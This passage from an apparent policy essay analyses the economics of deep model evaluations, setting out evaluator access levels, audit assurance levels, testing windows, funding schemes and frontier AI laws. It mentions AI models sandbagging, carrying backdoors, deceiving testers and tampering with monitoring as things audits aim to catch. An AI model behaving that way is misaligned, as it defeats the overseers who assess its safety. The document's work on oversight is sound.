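ARC's programme offers a partial way around this. Researchers could score an AI-written explanation of a network by comparing its predictions with what the network does, even if the explanation looked strange to people. That would make some vague questions about a model precise. But researchers can make this comparison only in situations they can run, which excludes those where they would most want to rely on the predictions.

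## Ways to lower or share the cost of an inconclusive attempt

AI has made software proofs much cheaper, but the lab still bears the cost if a deep study of a model fails. In the earlier example where outsiders got half the benefit, an answer was worth 100 to the lab, and each attempt cost 30 and had a 30% chance of success. Weitzman's index was $100 - 30/0.3 = 0$, so the lab could expect no net gain from trying.

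Policymakers and researchers have proposed ways to lower the cost of an attempt, raise its chance of success or get somebody else to pay. Other proposals would give the lab longer to decide, or change what regulators and customers accept as evidence of safety.

### Shared tools

Much of the cost of a deep method is set-up, which several labs could split. Suppose that 25 of the 30 goes on building tools and 5 on using them. If five labs share the building cost equally, each pays 10, and the index rises from 0 to

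$$100 - \frac{10}{0.3} \approx 67$$

The cheap check's index at half payoff is only 3.9, so the lab chooses the deep method first. Seven in ten attempts would still fail, but each failure would cost a third as much.

Labs have shared some tools, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Anthropic's circuit-tracing software. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages more sharing. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models, companies that sign the code recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but they don't promise to share anything in particular.

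How much labs save by sharing a tool depends on how much of it works on another lab's model. Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders fit only the Gemma models they were trained on, so another lab can copy the approach but has to pay for its own training runs. An auditing agent or a collection of planted-fault models should be easier to reuse. Sharing also adds a risk, because any kind of fault the common tool misses would get past every lab that relies on it.

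### Deeper access for outside evaluators

Better access to a model can raise the chance that a study produces an answer. A tester with black-box access has to sample many outputs to learn about rare behaviour. If the lab also reveals the probability of each token, the tester can calculate the chance that the model answers a prompt $x$ with a particular text $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

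If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries, a tester would need millions of samples to have a good chance of seeing it, but could calculate its probability by running the model once over the text of that answer. The calculation covers only the wordings the tester thinks of, so it doesn't replace sampling.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

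| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including training snapshots, written reasoning and a version without safety training | System prompt, outline of the training data, statements about internal tests | Finding obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Detailed descriptions of how the company ran its tests | Drawing out hidden abilities and testing safeguards harder |
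| AL3 | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any objective | Full internal reports and details of the training data | Searching the model's internals for sandbagging or hidden behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. They suggest AL3 when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. When they wrote, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

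The experiments with planted faults support AL2 better than AL3. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning on a single correct answer recovered the hidden abilities, which AL2 would allow. In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse on average than automated black-box tools. If deeper access raised the chance of an answer from 30% to 45%, the index at half payoff would rise from 0 to 33, but nobody has measured how much deeper access helps.

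The three kinds of access also depend on one another. An evaluator who has only a week can't make much use of a large number of internal reports. If a company can't offer more time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that it reveal token probabilities, since these give more precise results from fewer samples. But if the fault is a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), more time or information won't make up for a lack of white-box access.

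### Four levels of audit

An audit can examine a whole company, including its records, staff and unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes four levels of assurance, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can do | What it would still miss |
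|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Run private tests through a black-box connection, read selected documents, interview key staff | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Repeat some of the company's tests, use model internals to look for sandbagging, interview staff across the company | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
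| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Study any model or decision with white-box access, including extensive interpretability research | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verify the hardware, inspect sites at short notice, search for hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

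Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might gain from more auditing.

The higher levels protect mainly against a company that misleads its auditors, so reaching one doesn't always mean understanding the model more deeply. An AAL-4 auditor could be confident that a lab had run every test it reported and had no secret models, yet still not know whether the released model was deceptive. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues allow that the best alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses.

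The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirming a developer's assessment from testing the developer's claims with different methods. Confirmation can expose mistakes or selective reporting. But if the original test has a blind spot, repeating it correctly will give the same false reassurance, so only other methods are likely to help.

### What companies risk by giving access

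A company that reveals token probabilities may also reveal its model's size and parts of its design. An outsider with access to activations and gradients could in some cases reconstruct part of the model. A version without safety training could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to get past the safeguards would be valuable to attackers. An evaluator who works for several labs may carry ideas between them without meaning to.

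Access also takes staff time. Someone has to set up the connection, protect the documents and answer questions, often while the company is preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't start with a new negotiation.

They think companies can manage most of the security risks with measures common in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised work on site. Evaluators can also run white-box tools through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

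### More time and an earlier start

The EU's code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found much shorter periods in practice, including one week for outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. SecureBio's more recent work on GPT‑6.2 Astra ran for about three weeks, which is also less than 20 business days.

Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, twice the 14-day release window in the earlier example but still too short for a 30-day study. More time helps most when the study also gets faster. If shared tools cut an attempt to 10 days, a lab could make one attempt in 14 days and two in 28. If the attempts were independent, the second would raise the lab's chance of getting an answer from 30% to 51%.

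To give evaluators a longer window, the lab has to delay its release or freeze the model earlier. If it keeps training the model during those four weeks, the evaluators may study a different version from the one it releases.

Testing during training avoids the delay, because a slow study can begin months before the release decision. Anthropic already tests snapshots of models in training. Under the EU's code, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points in development, such as after a certain amount of computing, and may need to look deeper if the results are worrying. They do the full assessment before release but needn't repeat earlier work that still applies.

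That last rule would let a company use a deep study of a snapshot in its final assessment. But the code requires only quick tests during development, when the company has the most time for slow ones, and doesn't require the full assessment until there may be little time left.

A snapshot study is also worth less if the model changes later. If its answer is worth 70 to the lab instead of 100, the index with shared tools is still $70 - 10/0.3 \approx 37$, well above the cheap check's. Without shared tools, the index is $-30$, so starting earlier wouldn't be enough to make the study worthwhile.

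Hobbhahn argues that models can do harm before release, which is another reason to test early. Early studies still need a safe place to run, though. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that containing something much smarter than its makers remains hard.

### Paying for attempts

An outside funder can pay a lab or research group for each attempt, or only for answers. If an answer is worth 100 to the lab and an attempt has a 30% chance of success, either a grant of 20 towards each attempt or a prize of about 67 for each answer raises the index to 67. Both cost the funder an average of 20 per attempt.

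When a study fails, the research group loses 10 with a grant and 30 with a prize. A large lab can spread such losses over many projects, but a small group might not survive three failures in a row. Grants are therefore more useful for bringing in small groups.

A grant can also be too large. If the group pays only 10 of the cost and receives half of an answer worth 200, it gains from any attempt with more than a 10% chance of success, but the attempt is worthwhile for everyone together only above 15%. A grant of 15 would make the two thresholds equal, because the group would then bear half of the cost and receive half of the benefit. In practice, funders know neither the chance of success nor the value of an answer, and a group that gets paid whatever happens has less reason to be honest about poor prospects. Reviews at fixed dates, like those of Nanda's team, would limit the loss.

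Public funders support slow, uncertain research in other fields. The US National Cancer Institute, for example, supported an 18-year prostate cancer trial. In AI, ARIA funds long-term work on formal methods. O'Brien and colleagues expected research on how models reason to need larger programmes, but they specifically recommended spending over $10 million across two to five years on cybersecurity and infrastructure. Their short-term recommendations included independent evaluations of dangerous abilities. A funder could follow this advice and still give no money to deep studies of models.

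O'Brien and colleagues also recommend subsidising researchers' access to frontier models, which would lower the cost of both cheap checks and deep methods. A subsidy only for deep attempts would do more to shift researchers towards deep methods, but the funder would have to decide which projects count as deep.

New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year and forbid them from tying its pay to the results. The verifier would be paid even if it found nothing wrong or couldn't reach a firm conclusion. But the developer would still choose the verifier, which might soften its report in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues want funding for AAL-3 audits to come from a source other than the audited company, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits in general.

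### Credit for null results

A lab could make failure less costly for researchers by giving them credit for a careful study that finds no effect or reaches no answer. Suppose that a published null result is worth 10 to the group that produced it. In the example where the deep method only broke even, the expected gain becomes

$$0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 10 - 30 = 7$$

Other labs may benefit more. If the write-up shows convincingly that a method can't work, another lab can avoid spending 30 on the same attempt. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders gave other groups this kind of information.

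Psychology's Registered Reports show how to credit inconclusive studies without rewarding poor work. A lab could likewise record at the start what a deep study will test, when it will stop, and which findings would change the estimate of risk. Researchers who finished the study would then earn credit for following a good plan, whatever they found.

There is no good evidence yet that giving researchers credit for null results would change what AI labs do. Labs may also have commercial reasons to keep failures private, since a detailed account can show competitors which ideas to avoid. And if credit came too easily, researchers could get it for studies that were never likely to produce an answer.

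### What the law accepts as evidence

The EU, California and New York have rules for frontier developers, but none requires white-box evidence in every case or sets a fixed minimum testing time.

| Rules | White-box evidence | Testing time | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Access to activations and gradients "as appropriate" | 20 business days, as an example | Expected, with exceptions |
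| California's SB 53 | Not required | No minimum | The company describes its use of them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | No minimum | The company describes their involvement |

The EU's code, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, comes closest to requiring deep methods. Companies that sign it promise state-of-the-art evaluations that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. Its examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, trials with human participants and models with planted faults, but not interpretability. It mentions techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour only as one possible way to reduce risk.

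The code accepts a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk, which is sensible when a cheap check has a high detection rate. Another rule, which is more open to abuse, exempts a company from using outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is similar to one already judged safe. A model counts as similar if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would make it more dangerous.

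This exemption saves work on minor updates, and the company has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. But an unnoticed tendency to deceive wouldn't necessarily change the benchmark scores. A company that hadn't looked inside its new model might truthfully report no known difference and so avoid the outside tests that could have found one.

SB 53 (California, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also summarise their assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers choose their own methods, so cheap checks are enough if their framework relies on them. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which gives slow studies a schedule that doesn't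 depend on a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's, so it also depends heavily on what companies put in their own frameworks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make further rules. The July bill would have that office decide how much access verifiers get, but mainly so they can check whether a company followed its own framework.

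Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California enacted two laws in September that set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by 2029. The laws define the audits they cover as assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete one without studying why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

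*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If the government could block a release, evidence of safety could become much more valuable to a lab, but whether that favoured deep methods would depend on what evidence the government accepted.

### Rules that could backfire

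A rule that required white-box evidence could produce reports that only look deep. The easiest way to comply would be to train a small probe, print a chart of its scores and add a few examples of active features. Such a report could be accurate but give little insight into why the model behaves as it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to see instead of what is most dangerous.

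Penalties for breaking a published framework could also discourage ambitious promises. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, fines can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws' strictest duties cover companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue, for which these fines are small. A cautious lawyer might still advise a lab to promise a behavioural test it can certainly finish rather than a deep study that might fail.

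Rules about missing evidence have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That removes the advantage of hiding information. But if regulators treated every inconclusive study as a bad sign, labs would have another reason to choose tests that always return a score.

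A regulator could avoid much of this by judging a method on how well it works instead of whether it looks inside the model. The lab, or an outside group, would run the method on some models with planted faults and some sound ones, without knowing which were which, then report how often it found the faults, raised false alarms or gave no answer. Credit would depend on these results, so a cheap check that did well would get full credit and a deep-looking report that missed the faults would not. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones and change often enough that labs couldn't tune their methods to them. Somebody would also have to pay for trials of the slow methods, which have hardly any scores so far.
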